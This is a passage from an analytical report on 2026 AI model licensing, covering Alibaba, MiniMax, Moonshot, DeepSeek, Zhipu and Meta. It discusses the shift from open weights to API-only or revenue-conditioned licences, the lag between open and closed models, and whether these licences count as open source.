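- **Data.** The dictation would leave the hospital. DeepLearning.AI listed the Qwen3-Max API in Singapore and Beijing, and EU law restricts sending patients' data outside the EU without safeguards. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) is partly about this kind of control, and Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing for critical work.

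The data problem depends more on whether the weights are public than on who runs the computers. The Lyon firm could run a downloadable model on servers rented from a French host that promised to keep no recordings, but to use an API-only model it has to accept the terms of the maker or its partners.

The firm's third choice is to switch to another company's downloadable model. In 2026 there were several good ones for text, though fewer for speech. The firm would have to fine-tune again, but it could use its own recordings on its own servers. I think this would usually be the best choice for a firm with confidential data, as long as some company still publishes a suitable model.

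### Why outsiders can hardly continue the line

When Elastic changed its licence, Amazon forked the last open version of Elasticsearch. Nobody has done the same for Qwen3-Omni or Wan 2.2. By Jordamøn's count, developers had made 113,000 variations on Qwen's weights by early 2026. But they mostly fine-tuned the model for a narrower job or compressed it to run on smaller machines, and neither produces the next version Alibaba would have released.

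Programmers who fork a search engine have the same materials as its original developers, so they can read the code, find the slow part and rewrite it on an ordinary computer. Tan and colleagues argue that this is not true of large models. Someone with the weights has, in their phrase, "only the finished artifact", and would still need thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to train a successor.

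Volunteers are also short of data. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens, about sixteen times as many as in Common Corpus, the openly licensed collection. Volunteers could add text scraped from the web, as companies do, but they would have to filter it and take on the legal risk.

The later stages of training are perhaps harder to imitate. A company improves a model with examples written by its staff and with people's ratings of the model's answers. It also learns every day from its own chatbot what users ask for and where the model fails. Tan and colleagues note that companies rarely share such data. When dozens of firms host an open model, each sees only its own customers' questions, so people who want to develop later versions cannot collect the evidence of what to fix.

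A company with enough money can continue training a model from someone else's weights, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Cursor kept the improved weights private, so people who had been using Kimi K2.5 at home could not run them.

Tan and colleagues want governments to pay for public models, including running them and collecting feedback. They admit that European countries have spread their money over so many projects that none had enough computing power to build a leading model. Even a middling public model would have an advantage for the Lyon firm, because a government has less reason than Alibaba to close the next version once customers depend on it.

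### The companies' reasons

At the University of Hong Kong in November 2025, a professor asked Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, how the company made money by giving models away. "We don't make money from AI," he answered, according to the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. He said Alibaba earned money from the cloud computers customers used to run the models, and compared those customers to hotel guests, who would rather rent a room than build one. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has similarly argued that developers who try a small Qwen model on their own machines later need cloud computing for the finished product.

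Any host can download an Apache-licensed Qwen model and rent it out for less than Alibaba charges, without paying Alibaba. MongoDB had complained about Amazon on similar grounds, but Alibaba stood to lose less because it is itself the largest cloud company in China. The South China Morning Post gave the margins as less than 10% for Alibaba's cloud business and about 40–50% for OpenAI and Anthropic, which can charge more because nobody else may run their models without a deal. The comparison is rough because Alibaba's figure covers its whole cloud business, including storage and ordinary servers.

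By early 2026 Alibaba had set a target of $100 billion in yearly cloud revenue within five years, which Jordamøn calculates as growth of more than 40% a year. Ding (2026), in *Alibaba unveils third closed-source AI model in focus on profit*, links the closed models to weak results in Alibaba's online shops and explains that closing them lets the company keep more control and charge more users directly. In March Alibaba also raised some cloud and storage prices by up to 34%.

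Hwang, a reporter for the Korean site DigitalToday, summarised several other reasons that Alibaba's staff gave in public. Alibaba Cloud said the Omni models were less popular with developers, judging by downloads from Hugging Face. Jiang, however, reported in *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Omni tops Hugging Face AI ranking as Chinese open systems flourish* that Qwen3-Omni had reached first place on the site's list of trending models. Both could be right, because a model may attract a lot of attention for a week but few downloads over six months. Still, low demand is a better reason for not bothering with a release than for keeping the weights secret, and it can't explain the decision on Wan, which had 30 million downloads.

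Chujie Zheng, a Qwen researcher, wrote on X that building the best possible flagship always came first and that publishing smaller, less competitive models was not particularly urgent. This explains why a small model might arrive late, but not why Alibaba didn't release the flagship's weights, which would have been ready anyway.

Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese company Zhipu, was more direct. He told investors that customers who had meant to run Zhipu's models on their own servers were moving to its API, and that the company no longer needed open releases to become known abroad. Although he had a reason to please investors, I find this the most believable explanation because it accounts for the timing. Open releases bring attention to a little-known company, but it gains less from each new one once it is well known.

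*China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, an article in the Chinese-technology newsletter ChinaTalk, attributes the shift mainly to a shortage of money. It estimates that Gulf investors had put about $100 million into the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies that can't raise money from investors have to earn it from customers. This explanation fits Zhipu well but Alibaba less well, since Alibaba had pledged $53 billion for AI infrastructure over three years.

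Critics of the closures mostly accepted that companies need income but questioned whether closing the models was a good way to get it. Daniel Yue of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who studies the business of open source, told the South China Morning Post that most AI companies mix open and closed parts. Google, for example, gives away the Android operating system and earns money from searches made on it. On this view, Alibaba could keep publishing models and sell the software around them, such as Wukong, its AI service for businesses.

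The comparison with Android is imperfect because Google's search engine is a separate product that phone makers can't copy from the Android code, whereas a rival with a model's weights has most of what Alibaba was selling. Yue's advice would suit Alibaba best if customers came to care more about Wukong than about the model inside it.

ChinaTalk also concedes to the critics that a company gets attention more easily with an open model than with "a closed one no-one wants to pay for". One reader replied that China was only starting a long, slow move towards a mixture of open and closed models, and might still publish far more open ones than the United States. The smaller Qwen3.6 models fit that prediction. When Alibaba Cloud launched Qwen3.6-Plus, it promised to publish selected models "in developer-friendly sizes", and it has since published them.

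### How long a closed model stays ahead

A company that charges extra for a closed model needs it to be better than anything customers can download. The research group Epoch AI measures this advantage with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. The gap was 8 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At Epoch AI's previous measurement, in October 2025, the lag was three months and the gap about 7 points.

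Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, reached a similar figure with a different method. It used measurements by the research organisation METR of the longest tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. That length had been doubling every 5.5 months for closed models. The best closed model at a given moment could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one, which corresponds to a lag of 4.4 months.

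If the average lag holds and a company launches the world's best model on 1 January, selling it only through an API, another company will publish equally good weights around 1 May. Any host can then offer an equivalent model for little more than the cost of running it. The first company therefore has about four months to charge for being ahead, and needs a new version by May to keep doing so. HashiCorp gave itself four years of exclusivity for each version of Terraform. A model's maker probably gets less than a tenth of that time from quality alone.

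Alibaba's period is even shorter because its closed models were not the best in the world. Qwen3.7-Max ranked fifth or seventh on the Intelligence Index, depending on the other models' settings, so part of the four months had already passed when it launched. To charge more than its Chinese rivals, Alibaba had to outperform the models that DeepSeek, Moonshot and others were giving away.

By the same arithmetic, xAI seems to have given up little by releasing its models late. It published Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when the model was about a year old. Other companies' open models would have caught up with it after three or four months, so the release offered little to rivals or ordinary users. Researchers who wanted to study how Grok worked benefited most.

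The lag varies a lot by task. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model for computer security in October 2026 was six to seven months behind, and the lag was about seven months on a test of following furniture assembly instructions from photographs. A company selling security tools could charge a premium for longer than one selling a general chatbot.

The lag between open and closed models could also grow, since it depends on companies continuing to publish good models. If Alibaba, Zhipu and their rivals all withheld the weights of their best versions, the remaining open models would fall further behind, and each company could charge more for longer. Any one of them could then win many users by publishing its weights. It's hard to tell whether the first closures had already widened the gap by spring 2026, because one extra month is a small difference between two averages.

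### Why many teams still choose APIs

Customers may keep paying for an API after a free model has caught up. In May 2026 Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers around the world who were adding AI to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models, and 21% used only closed ones.

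The order reverses for finished products. Of the developers who used open models, 51% ran them in production, meaning in products that customers use, compared with 63% of those who used closed models. The gap was smaller among everyone surveyed, with about 40% running an open model in production and about 45% running a closed one.

The table gives the four difficulties with open models that developers named most often and, for comparison, the share who complained about quality.

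| Difficulty | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Cost of computers | 27% |
| Security, privacy or legal compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Setting up and scaling the service | 23% |
| Model not good enough | 17% |

Only 17% complained about quality, which ranked near the bottom of Mozilla's list. An API supplier takes on nearly all the other work. The Lyon firm, for example, has to keep a server running in every hospital, replace broken machines and install security fixes, while an API customer only has to pay the bill. Running a model in-house helps with compliance by keeping the data private, but the firm then has to prove that its own system is secure.

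The share of closed models that were in production rose with company size, from 54% at small businesses to 73% at the largest. The share of open models hardly rose, from 53% to 57%, although large companies have more engineers. SlashData concludes that companies can't solve the problem by spending more and need better tools. I'm less sure. A large company may find it easier to sign a contract with Microsoft or Google, which it already buys from, than to get a downloaded model past its security department. In that case, better tools would help less than a supplier who took responsibility for the open model.

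Business Standard (2026) gives some support to this reading from Mozilla's report. Projects that companies set up with an established supplier reached production 67% of the time, compared with 33% for those they built entirely in-house. Companies may give suppliers their easier projects, so the supplier may not explain the whole difference.

Mozilla campaigns for open source, so it has a reason to find that open models are nearly as good as closed ones and need only better tools. Yet the figure least favourable to its side is its own estimate that open models handle about a third of AI use but earn 4% of the revenue. For Alibaba's finance department, that gap was probably a stronger argument than anything the company's researchers wrote on X.

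### API-only models that people called open source

Because most Qwen models were downloadable, Alibaba's staff sometimes described the whole family as open source. In summer 2025 Ye Jieping, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, claimed that Qwen had achieved "full-scale and full-modality open-sourcing", according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025). He presumably meant that Alibaba published models of every size and for every kind of input. But Qwen2.5-Max, the largest, was then API-only. Alibaba's newsroom had already called it proprietary in February, and had used "open-sourced" only for other Qwen models in the same announcement. Nobody seems to have corrected Ye's statement on the page.

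The second case is a 2026 presentation at EPFL, the Swiss technical university, in which one of Alibaba Cloud's slides is headed "The Largest and Most Comprehensive Open-Source Model Family". The models listed under the heading include Qwen-3.5-Plus and the trillion-weight version of Qwen-Max. Listeners who knew the family would have understood that the heading applied to most of it, but someone choosing a model from the slide could reasonably have looked for Qwen-Max's weights and found none. There is no sign of a correction here either.

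Alibaba had a fair defence in both cases, since it had published hundreds of models and the claim that Qwen is open source was roughly true of the family as a whole. But the claim doesn't necessarily apply to every version.

Users make a related mistake about licences. In *Licence?*, a question on Hugging Face, migtissera had read on Twitter that a Qwen model was under Apache 2.0 but found a different licence on its page. The reply was that only the models smaller than 72B had moved to Apache 2.0. The weights were at least downloadable, and the user caught the error by comparing the rumour with the licence file.

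The same check works for API-only models, but a Hugging Face listing does not mean a model's weights can be downloaded. The site also hosts demos that send a visitor's text to a company's API, including one from Alibaba for Qwen-Max-0428. Open Source For You noted that people could also reach Qwen3-Max-Preview through a tool on Hugging Face. To find out whether they can keep a particular version, readers can check its page for weight files and a licence that covers them.

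## Downloadable weights with revenue conditions, April–September 2026

Between April and September 2026, the Chinese companies MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Alibaba released some of their best models on terms more restrictive than the Apache licence but less restrictive than API-only access. Anyone could download the weights, but the licences required certain businesses to ask permission before earning money with the models. The conditions mostly apply to companies that sell hosted inference, which means running a model on their own servers and charging others for access.

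This was more open than Alibaba's earlier approach of offering its previous Max models only through an API. Moonshot's terms became more restrictive, as its licence for Kimi K2 had only required large companies to display the model's name.

### Seven licences

| Model | Weights published | Who needs the maker's permission | Income that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | April 2026 | Anyone using it commercially | No minimum |
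| MiniMax M3 | June 2026 | Commercial users above $20 million a year | Revenue of the product that uses the model |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | Sellers of hosted inference above $20 million | All revenue of the company and its affiliates, over any 12 months in a row |
| MiniMax H3 (video) | By August 2026 | Everyone in the US, EU, UK and South Korea; elsewhere, commercial users above $20 million a year | Yearly revenue |
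| Qwen3.8-Max | 12 August 2026 | Sellers of hosted inference or AI work assistants above $50 million | All revenue of the company and its affiliates, over any 12 months in a row |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 26 August 2026 | Any seller of hosted inference or AI work assistants | No minimum |
| Qwen-Image 2.1 | 20 September 2026 | Anyone using it commercially | No minimum |

The $20 million revenue limit for M3 applies to a single product, so a huge company can stay under it while that product's revenue is small. Kimi K3's limit, also $20 million, applies to the revenue of the whole corporate group, whether or not any of it comes from AI.

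### MiniMax tightens and then loosens its terms

MiniMax first described the M2.7 licence as a "modified MIT license". The revised text, in ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026*, copies much of the MIT wording but grants rights only for non-commercial purposes. Any commercial use, defined as use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation", requires prior written permission. An appendix bans all military uses.

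Developers complained on the model's Hugging Face page, and some had noticed that the project's files contained a milder licence six hours before the release. Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, replied there, agreeing that "modified MIT" had been a poor description and changing it. He also said that some of his colleagues had not wanted to publish the weights at all, and warned that a backlash would strengthen their case.

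MiniMax said it banned commercial use because some hosts had compressed its models too heavily, set them up wrongly or offered a different model under the same name, and disappointed users blamed MiniMax. One developer replied that the company should instead use its trademark to stop hosts from using the name "MiniMax" unless they ran the model properly. This is a good objection, because a trademark rule would have dealt with bad hosts, whereas the licence also stops a law firm from running an excellent copy for its own clients.

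Another developer gave the example of a volunteer who uses M2.7 to fix a graphics bug in Linux. Companies use Linux commercially, so on this reading the fix would put "illegal code" into the system. That goes too far, because the licence restricts use of the model and works derived from it, and a bug fix is probably neither. But MiniMax seems to have accepted that the text was unclear, and the revised version lists free uses, including personal use of a self-hosted copy for coding. It is still unclear whether these cover a freelance programmer who sells the resulting code.

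M3, released in June, has looser terms. According to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax-M3*, commercial users must display "Built with MiniMax M3". Those with less than $20 million in annual revenue must also notify MiniMax once by email, and those above that amount need written permission. Huxiu specifies that this means revenue from the product or service concerned.

Several developers thanked MiniMax for listening. One of them pointed out in MiniMax's discussion forum for the model that the definition of commercial use was still ambiguous. Some people read it as covering only firms that sell access to the model, and others as covering almost any business use.

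### What Moonshot and Alibaba mean by hosting

Moonshot AI's licence for *Kimi-K3* adds conditions to the MIT licence. The main one requires a company to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 "for any commercial purpose" if the company or any of its affiliates runs a "Model as a Service" business and the group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months.

Model as a Service means giving outsiders access to a language model in a way that lets them control its inputs, settings or training data to a meaningful degree. A company provides such a service if it sells an API to which customers can send any text. Tax software that uses Kimi K3 to explain the boxes on a form doesn't count, because the model works only inside one feature. Websites that merely pass requests to another company's servers are also exempt.

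The wording covers more than hosting Kimi K3. For example, a large cloud company that sells access to other firms' models would need Moonshot's agreement to use Kimi K3 commercially, even if it only wanted the model to summarise messages in its email program. The email feature is not Model as a Service, but the company runs such a business elsewhere.

"Any" 12 consecutive months could also include past years. A company that earned $25 million in 2023 but now earns $10 million would seem to be over the limit. The licence also doesn't define "affiliate", which could be a problem for a start-up with a large corporate investor. Apache 2.0 avoids that problem by defining common control.

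Moonshot kept Kimi K2's display condition, with the same size limits, but the name to display is now "Kimi K3". Both conditions exempt internal use, meaning use that gives outsiders no access to the model, its outputs or its capabilities. They also exempt use through Moonshot's own products or a "certified inference partner". A certified partner's customers therefore clearly don't have to display the name, which Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI had left uncertain.

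Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max has the same structure but a higher limit of $50 million. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the licence has the same display condition as Kimi K3's. It also restricts a second kind of business, the "AI work assistant".

Huxiu reports that the licence defines this as mainly a product for coding or office work, such as Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork. A translation tool or a shopping assistant doesn't count. Two weeks later Alibaba used the term again in the Qwen Community License 1.0 for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a preview of its next design. That licence also exempts an AI feature in a product with another main purpose.

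Cursor would need Alibaba's permission to build a downloaded copy of Qwen3.8-Max into its code editor. With Kimi K3, it would probably only have to display the model's name, because an editor is not an API and Moonshot's licence doesn't restrict work assistants.

The Flash-Next licence has no revenue threshold, so even a student who charges ten friends for access to the model, or sells them a small coding assistant based on it, needs a separate licence from Alibaba. Huxiu noticed this change within a day. Alibaba may have wanted this control only over an experimental model, or it may have decided that a $50 million threshold exempted too many hosts.

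Downloadable weights can also lack features of the API version. According to Qwen's page for the Qwen3.8-Max weights, they accept only text and always reason before answering. The version that Alibaba sells through its API also accepts images and lets customers turn reasoning off. So even a company with permission to host the weights cannot offer the same product as Alibaba.

### Image and video models

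Alibaba published Qwen-Image 2.1, which creates and edits pictures, under a research licence that forbids commercial use without a separate agreement. Cornelißen (2026), in *Modell-News*, notes that the four earlier Qwen-Image models are all under Apache 2.0. A design studio that uses one of those can keep it, but needs a separate agreement to switch its commercial work to 2.1. Unlike the older models, 2.1 can produce transparent backgrounds directly and combine ten reference pictures.

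Atlas Cloud, which sells access to models, reports that the licence for MiniMax's video model H3 excludes the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and that the exclusion covers videos made with the model as well as its weights. A French advertising agency therefore couldn't avoid the restriction by having someone in Brazil run the model. Elsewhere, companies with more than $20 million in yearly revenue need permission.

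According to Huxiu, Lee attributed the exclusion of the United States to Hollywood studios' copyright lawsuits against MiniMax. MiniMax cited changing regulation as the reason for the other three exclusions. Organisations in the excluded places may apply for a licence if they promise to take suitable precautions.

People everywhere may still use H3 through MiniMax's API, which the company says has built-in safeguards. This makes the legal explanation more believable, because MiniMax can block requests for a famous cartoon character on its own servers but not on someone else's. The arrangement also benefits MiniMax commercially, since customers in the richest markets can use only the paid version.

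### Three firms

The conditions are easier to compare with three invented firms, all of them in Singapore so that they are outside the countries H3 excludes.

- A start-up has revenue of $19 million a year, all of it from selling access to open-weight models.
- A cloud giant has revenue of $10 billion a year and is about to offer AI models for the first time.
- A manufacturer of pumps has revenue of $5 billion a year and runs a model on its own servers, where its engineers use it to search old repair reports.

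| Model | Start-up | Cloud giant | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | Needs permission | Needs permission | Probably needs permission |
| MiniMax M3 | Free, with the label and a notice | Free at first, with the label and a notice | Probably free; may need the label and a notice |
| Kimi K3 | Free | Needs an agreement before the first sale | Free |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Free | Needs a licence before the first sale | Free |
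| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Needs a licence | Needs a licence | Free |

If its revenue grows by 2% a month, the start-up can host Kimi K3 without an agreement for about three months, until its revenue over the past 12 months passes $20 million. It could sell Qwen3.8-Max without one for roughly four years, until that total reached $50 million. If the cloud giant bought the start-up, the two would be affiliates, and the start-up would immediately need agreements for both models.

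The cloud giant needs Moonshot's agreement even if its new service has no customers, because all of the company's revenue counts. Under M3's licence, it could start selling access and would need permission only once that service earned more than $20 million a year. This resembles the terms of the game engine Unreal, which Huxiu mentions as a comparison. Developers use Unreal free until a game earns more than a set amount.

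The manufacturer is in the easiest position because it neither sells access to a model nor makes work assistants, and Kimi K3 and both Qwen models exempt internal use. M2.7 is the exception, since a company that uses a model to save money is presumably seeking "commercial advantage". Lee wrote that businesses would not necessarily have to pay, but asked them to get in touch.

The manufacturer's position would change if it used the model in its products, for example as a Kimi K3 assistant in its pumps' control panels that answers customers' maintenance questions. This would no longer be internal use. It still wouldn't be Model as a Service, because the model would work only inside one feature, so the firm would need no agreement. But if the pumps brought in more than $20 million a month, the panel would have to display "Kimi K3".

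If the firm then let customers send the assistant any text through an API, it would be running a Model as a Service business with revenue of $5 billion. It would need Moonshot's agreement for the API and, going by the licence's wording, for the control panels too, so it would be sensible to ask before launching the API.

### Why the licences target hosting

Companies that host a model trained by someone else do not have to recover the cost of training it. Suppose a developer spends $60 million on training and expects to sell 60 trillion tokens before the model is out of date. If its running costs are $2 per million tokens, it must charge $3 to break even. A rival with the same running costs can download the weights and charge $2.20 at a profit.

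A revenue share would close most of this gap. If the rival had to give the model's maker 30% of its sales, it would need to charge about $2.86 per million tokens to cover its running costs, and the maker would receive 86 cents of that. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a percentage of a host's revenue can be worth more to a model company than a fee for each download.

Hosting has also become a bigger business. *免费的代价* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, reports that software agents, which work through a task in many steps, use tens or hundreds of times as many tokens as a simple question. It also reports that Moonshot got more than 70% of its income from its API, and that this income was growing quickly. A host that offered Kimi K3 more cheaply would be competing for Moonshot's main source of income. MongoDB complained of similar competition from Amazon,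 though a database costs much less to develop than a model costs to train.

A manufacturer that runs Kimi K3 in its own factory also avoids paying for the API. But Moonshot would struggle to detect this, and the manufacturer may later recommend the model or hire Moonshot to help. Enforcement against hosts is much easier because they have to advertise the models they sell.

One developer suggested that MiniMax use the AGPL. This would not have solved the problem, because a host that ran the weights unmodified would owe MiniMax nothing.

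### DeepSeek and Zhipu keep the MIT licence

DeepSeek had the same rivals but did not change its licence. On 13 August 2026 it published new weights for its V4-Pro model under the MIT licence, so any cloud company could host them. On the same day it raised its own API prices and began charging more at busy times. The peak price for output rose from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens.

In Huxiu's view, this makes sense because the weights are free, while customers who use DeepSeek's own service pay for its computers, speed and reliability. According to leaked notes from an investor meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that he set prices to recover costs in ten months and that other hosts could not match DeepSeek's costs.

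That may have been true at 6 yuan. At 27 yuan, a host with much higher costs than DeepSeek's can still undercut it, as Huxiu also recognises. The MIT licence therefore indirectly limits how far DeepSeek can raise its prices. If too many customers leave for cheaper hosts, DeepSeek will have to lower its price or give them another reason to stay.

Zhipu at first restricted its models to non-commercial research, and later to companies that registered. It moved its main open models to the MIT licence with GLM-4.5, and released GLM-5.3-Flash under the same licence on 26 August 2026.

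| Period | Zhipu's API business |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Revenue of 190 million yuan, 26.3% of the company's total |
| First quarter of 2026 | Prices rose by 83% and use rose by 400% |
| First half of 2026 | Revenue of 825 million yuan, 86.5% of the total |
| End of August 2026 | Annualised revenue of about $1.6 billion |

The last figure is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so it shows how fast the business was growing, not what Zhipu had earned in a year. Its half-year revenue was only about $120 million.

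In 2025 Zhipu made nearly three quarters of its revenue from installing models on customers' own machines. An MIT licence makes it easy for customers to install the models themselves without paying, but Zhipu grew by selling its API instead. TMTPost argues that a company that sells access through its own API can treat free copies as advertising, because some of their users will later become customers. A company that relies on others to host its models has more need of a licence that requires those hosts to pay.

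The argument fits Zhipu better than it fits Moonshot, which also earned most of its income from its API but still restricted hosting. Zhipu's results don't prove that the MIT licence caused its growth, because demand for coding agents rose for everyone in 2026 and Zhipu might have grown as quickly with a stricter licence. They do show that a company can raise its prices sharply while giving its weights away, at least when demand is strong.

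To attract users, Zhipu also offered GLM-5.3-Flash free and without a name on two developer sites for six days before the release. More than 500,000 people tried it, and Zhipu paid for all the computing. Its chief executive had told investors that the company no longer needed open releases to become known abroad, but it evidently still found them useful.

### The talks over 30%

Moonshot's licence does not set a price. According to TMTPost, passing $20 million only obliges a host to negotiate, and the widely reported 30% is a term Moonshot has asked some large customers for. A host that needs an agreement has no guarantee that Moonshot will offer one.

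On 26 August Reuters reported that Moonshot was in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about selling Kimi K3 on their clouds, and that it wanted up to 30% of the revenue from the service. Reuters cited three unnamed people, who described the talks as early. None of the cloud companies confirmed the terms.

TMTPost's *微软、谷歌、亚马逊三大云巨头，现在要给Kimi交模型税了！* (2026) compares this with the 20% that Microsoft used to pay OpenAI for selling its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. It suggests that the percentage may be the easiest part to settle. If an airline pays a cloud company $50 million a year for a discounted package of servers, storage and several AI models, the cloud company and Kimi K3's developer would have to agree how much of that came from Kimi K3.

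Moonshot would also need to check how many tokens the cloud company had sold, and only the cloud company has those records. Moonshot would like to see how customers use the model so that it can improve the next version, but the cloud company has promised to keep its customers' data private.

The cloud companies could also manage without Kimi K3. Google has its own models, and Amazon and Microsoft sell those of several other companies. All three can host DeepSeek's models under the MIT licence without paying a licence fee. Moonshot's best argument is that customers ask for Kimi K3 by name. Moonshot was also preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, and in TMTPost's view, merely being in talks with the three companies would impress investors.

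Alibaba also planned to ask large businesses for a share of their revenue from Qwen3.8-Max but had not yet chosen the percentage, according to a Reuters report cited in The American Bazaar's *Alibaba plans revenue sharing for major users of Qwen AI model* (2026).

### The few confirmed deals

By September 2026 the companies had confirmed only a few agreements. The Chinese IT company Chinasoft International told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 20 July that it would share token revenue with Moonshot, but did not publish the percentage. This was a week before the Kimi K3 weights came out, so Chinasoft probably didn't make the agreement because of the licence's hosting condition.

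The American cloud company DigitalOcean also confirmed a commercial agreement with Moonshot. Its chief executive, Paddy Srinivasan, said such payments buy help with running the model efficiently and early access to the next version. He called this "a tried and tested open-source 'freemium' model". A host might well pay for these services even if the licence let it sell Kimi K3 without paying Moonshot. If so, Moonshot would have received part of the income that people attribute to the licence anyway.

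MiniMax sells some commercial licences through Comfy, which makes software that artists use to run image and video models. According to Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing*, smaller customers pay a fixed monthly fee and large ones negotiate a yearly price, but neither price is public. MiniMax also earned money by building an Arabic model based on M3 for HUMAIN, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. HUMAIN released the model on 3 September. Any skilled firm could have done this work, subject to M3's licence, but a model's maker has an advantage.

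Huxiu doubts that the revenue conditions have brought in much so far. It notes that SiliconFlow, the largest independent seller of hosted inference in China, had total revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025, well below the limits for both Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Within China, the conditions therefore affect only a few giants, such as the cloud businesses of ByteDance and Baidu.

Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the $20 million limit "comically low" and expects almost every cloud company that resells models to exceed it. The two judgements are compatible because American hosts tend to be much larger. However, SiliconFlow would need permission for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, because Alibaba removed the limit below which hosts don't need permission.

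If a large host refused to sign, Moonshot could have difficulty in court, because it is unsettled whether a company owns copyright in its weights. Big cloud companies would probably sign anyway, because they sell thousands of other licensed products and would not want a reputation for ignoring licences. They would also lose access to the next Kimi model if they refused and fell out with Moonshot. A small host abroad would risk less by refusing, but it also has less revenue to share.

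A bank that uses Qwen3.8-Max needs a licence from Alibaba only if it starts selling access to the model or a competing work assistant, however successful the bank becomes. eWeek (2026) overstates the reach of these conditions. It describes the small Qwen3.8-27B model, which Alibaba released under Apache 2.0 two days after the Max weights, as a way to attract users who would later need the larger model, and claims that "any truly successful enterprise eventually pays a toll".

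### Whether the licences are open source

None of the seven licences meets the Open Source Definition, most plainly because criterion 6 bars discrimination against fields of endeavour. M2.7 and Qwen-Image 2.1 exclude commercial use. The Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 licences bar hosting unless the host is small or has an agreement, and Alibaba restricts office and coding assistants on the same terms. The Open Source Initiative rejected Elastic's licence in 2021 for restricting cloud services, so it would presumably reject these too.

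Criterion 5 forbids discrimination against persons or groups. H3 fails it by excluding whole countries, and Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and M3 treat companies differently according to their revenue. Criterion 7 requires that everyone who receives the work get the rights without signing anything further, which rules out the separate agreements.

Kimi K3's licence lets anyone who does not sell access to models do almost anything with the model, including sell copies of the weights, and they owe Moonshot nothing unless their product becomes very large. M2.7's licence gives a business hardly any rights without permission. Yet both are in the lowest class of the G7's scheme, "Weights Available AI", together with Llama.

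HashiCorp's licence makes each version of Terraform open source after four years. The Kimi K3 licence has no such date, so its hosting condition will still apply when the model is obsolete. Moonshot would lose little by adding an expiry date, since Epoch AI found that free models catch up with the best closed ones within months.

### What companies and journalists called the models

Moonshot AI called its licence for Kimi K2 "modified MIT", but Willison (2026) noticed that it dropped this description for Kimi K3. A copy of the company's *Kimi K3* model description advertises "Open Frontier Weights" and says that they have been released under the Kimi K3 License.

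Alibaba called Qwen3.8-Max the first model of its class to have an "open release", which is accurate if "open" means downloadable. But according to eWeek, Alibaba also called Qwen the world's most downloaded "open-source model family". "Open-source" is accurate for the many Apache-licensed versions, including Qwen3.8-27B, but not for the Max model that Alibaba published in the same week.

Journalists used the terms less consistently. The Decoder's headline was *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks with 2.4 trillion parameters*. The American Bazaar called the same model both open source and open-weight in one sentence, then explained that large businesses would have to pay. TMTPost treated Kimi K3 as open source in one article and told readers that open source does not mean free commercial use, although under the Open Source Definition commercial users need no further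 permission. Eight days later, it explained in another article that the model was open-weight and did not meet the international definition of open source.

Users also argued about the term "open-weight". In *I was here!!! Bemol*, a thread on the Kimi K3 page, one person insisted that the model was "Open Weight, not Open Source". Another replied that it was "not even open weights" because large hosts had to ask permission, and preferred to call it licensable. The second writer was using "open" to mean free of restrictions. Most people in the field use "open-weight" for any model they can download, so a company can learn little from the term about what it may do with the model.

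Short summaries of the licence terms can mislead. The hosting company Baseten tells its customers that providers of Model as a Service with more than $50 million in annual revenue need a licence for Qwen3.8-Max. It doesn't mention that the conditions also cover work assistants, so a firm planning to build one could think it doesn't need a licence. NVIDIA's page for *MiniMax-M3* describes the model as ready for non-commercial use, although the licence allows commercial use under certain conditions.

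Comfy reports that some users believe MiniMax's music generator, Music 3, is under Apache 2.0 because its licence file mentions Apache. That mention refers to Qwen3-8B, the Apache-licensed model MiniMax started from. Music 3 has its own licence, which requires companies with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to get permission for commercial use.

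## Open and closed flagships and the US policy dispute, July–December 2026

Alibaba published the weights of its best model in August 2026 but withheld those of the next one in November. Meta, which had launched its Muse models without weights in April, had made a large one downloadable by mid-October. Meanwhile, Moonshot's Kimi K3 started an argument in the United States about whether to ban downloadable Chinese models.

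### Meta's Muse models

Muse Spark was Meta's first new AI model in a year. *Life After Llama*, from DeepLearning.AI, describes it as a turn away from the strategy behind Llama. Fortune (2026) reported in April that few people would be able to use it outside Meta's products, at least at first. Meta then released more models in quick succession.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Form of release |
|---|---|---|
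| April | Muse Spark | No weights |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | No weights |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion weights | Weights, Apache 2.0 |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | API-only |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion weights | Weights, Muse Model License |

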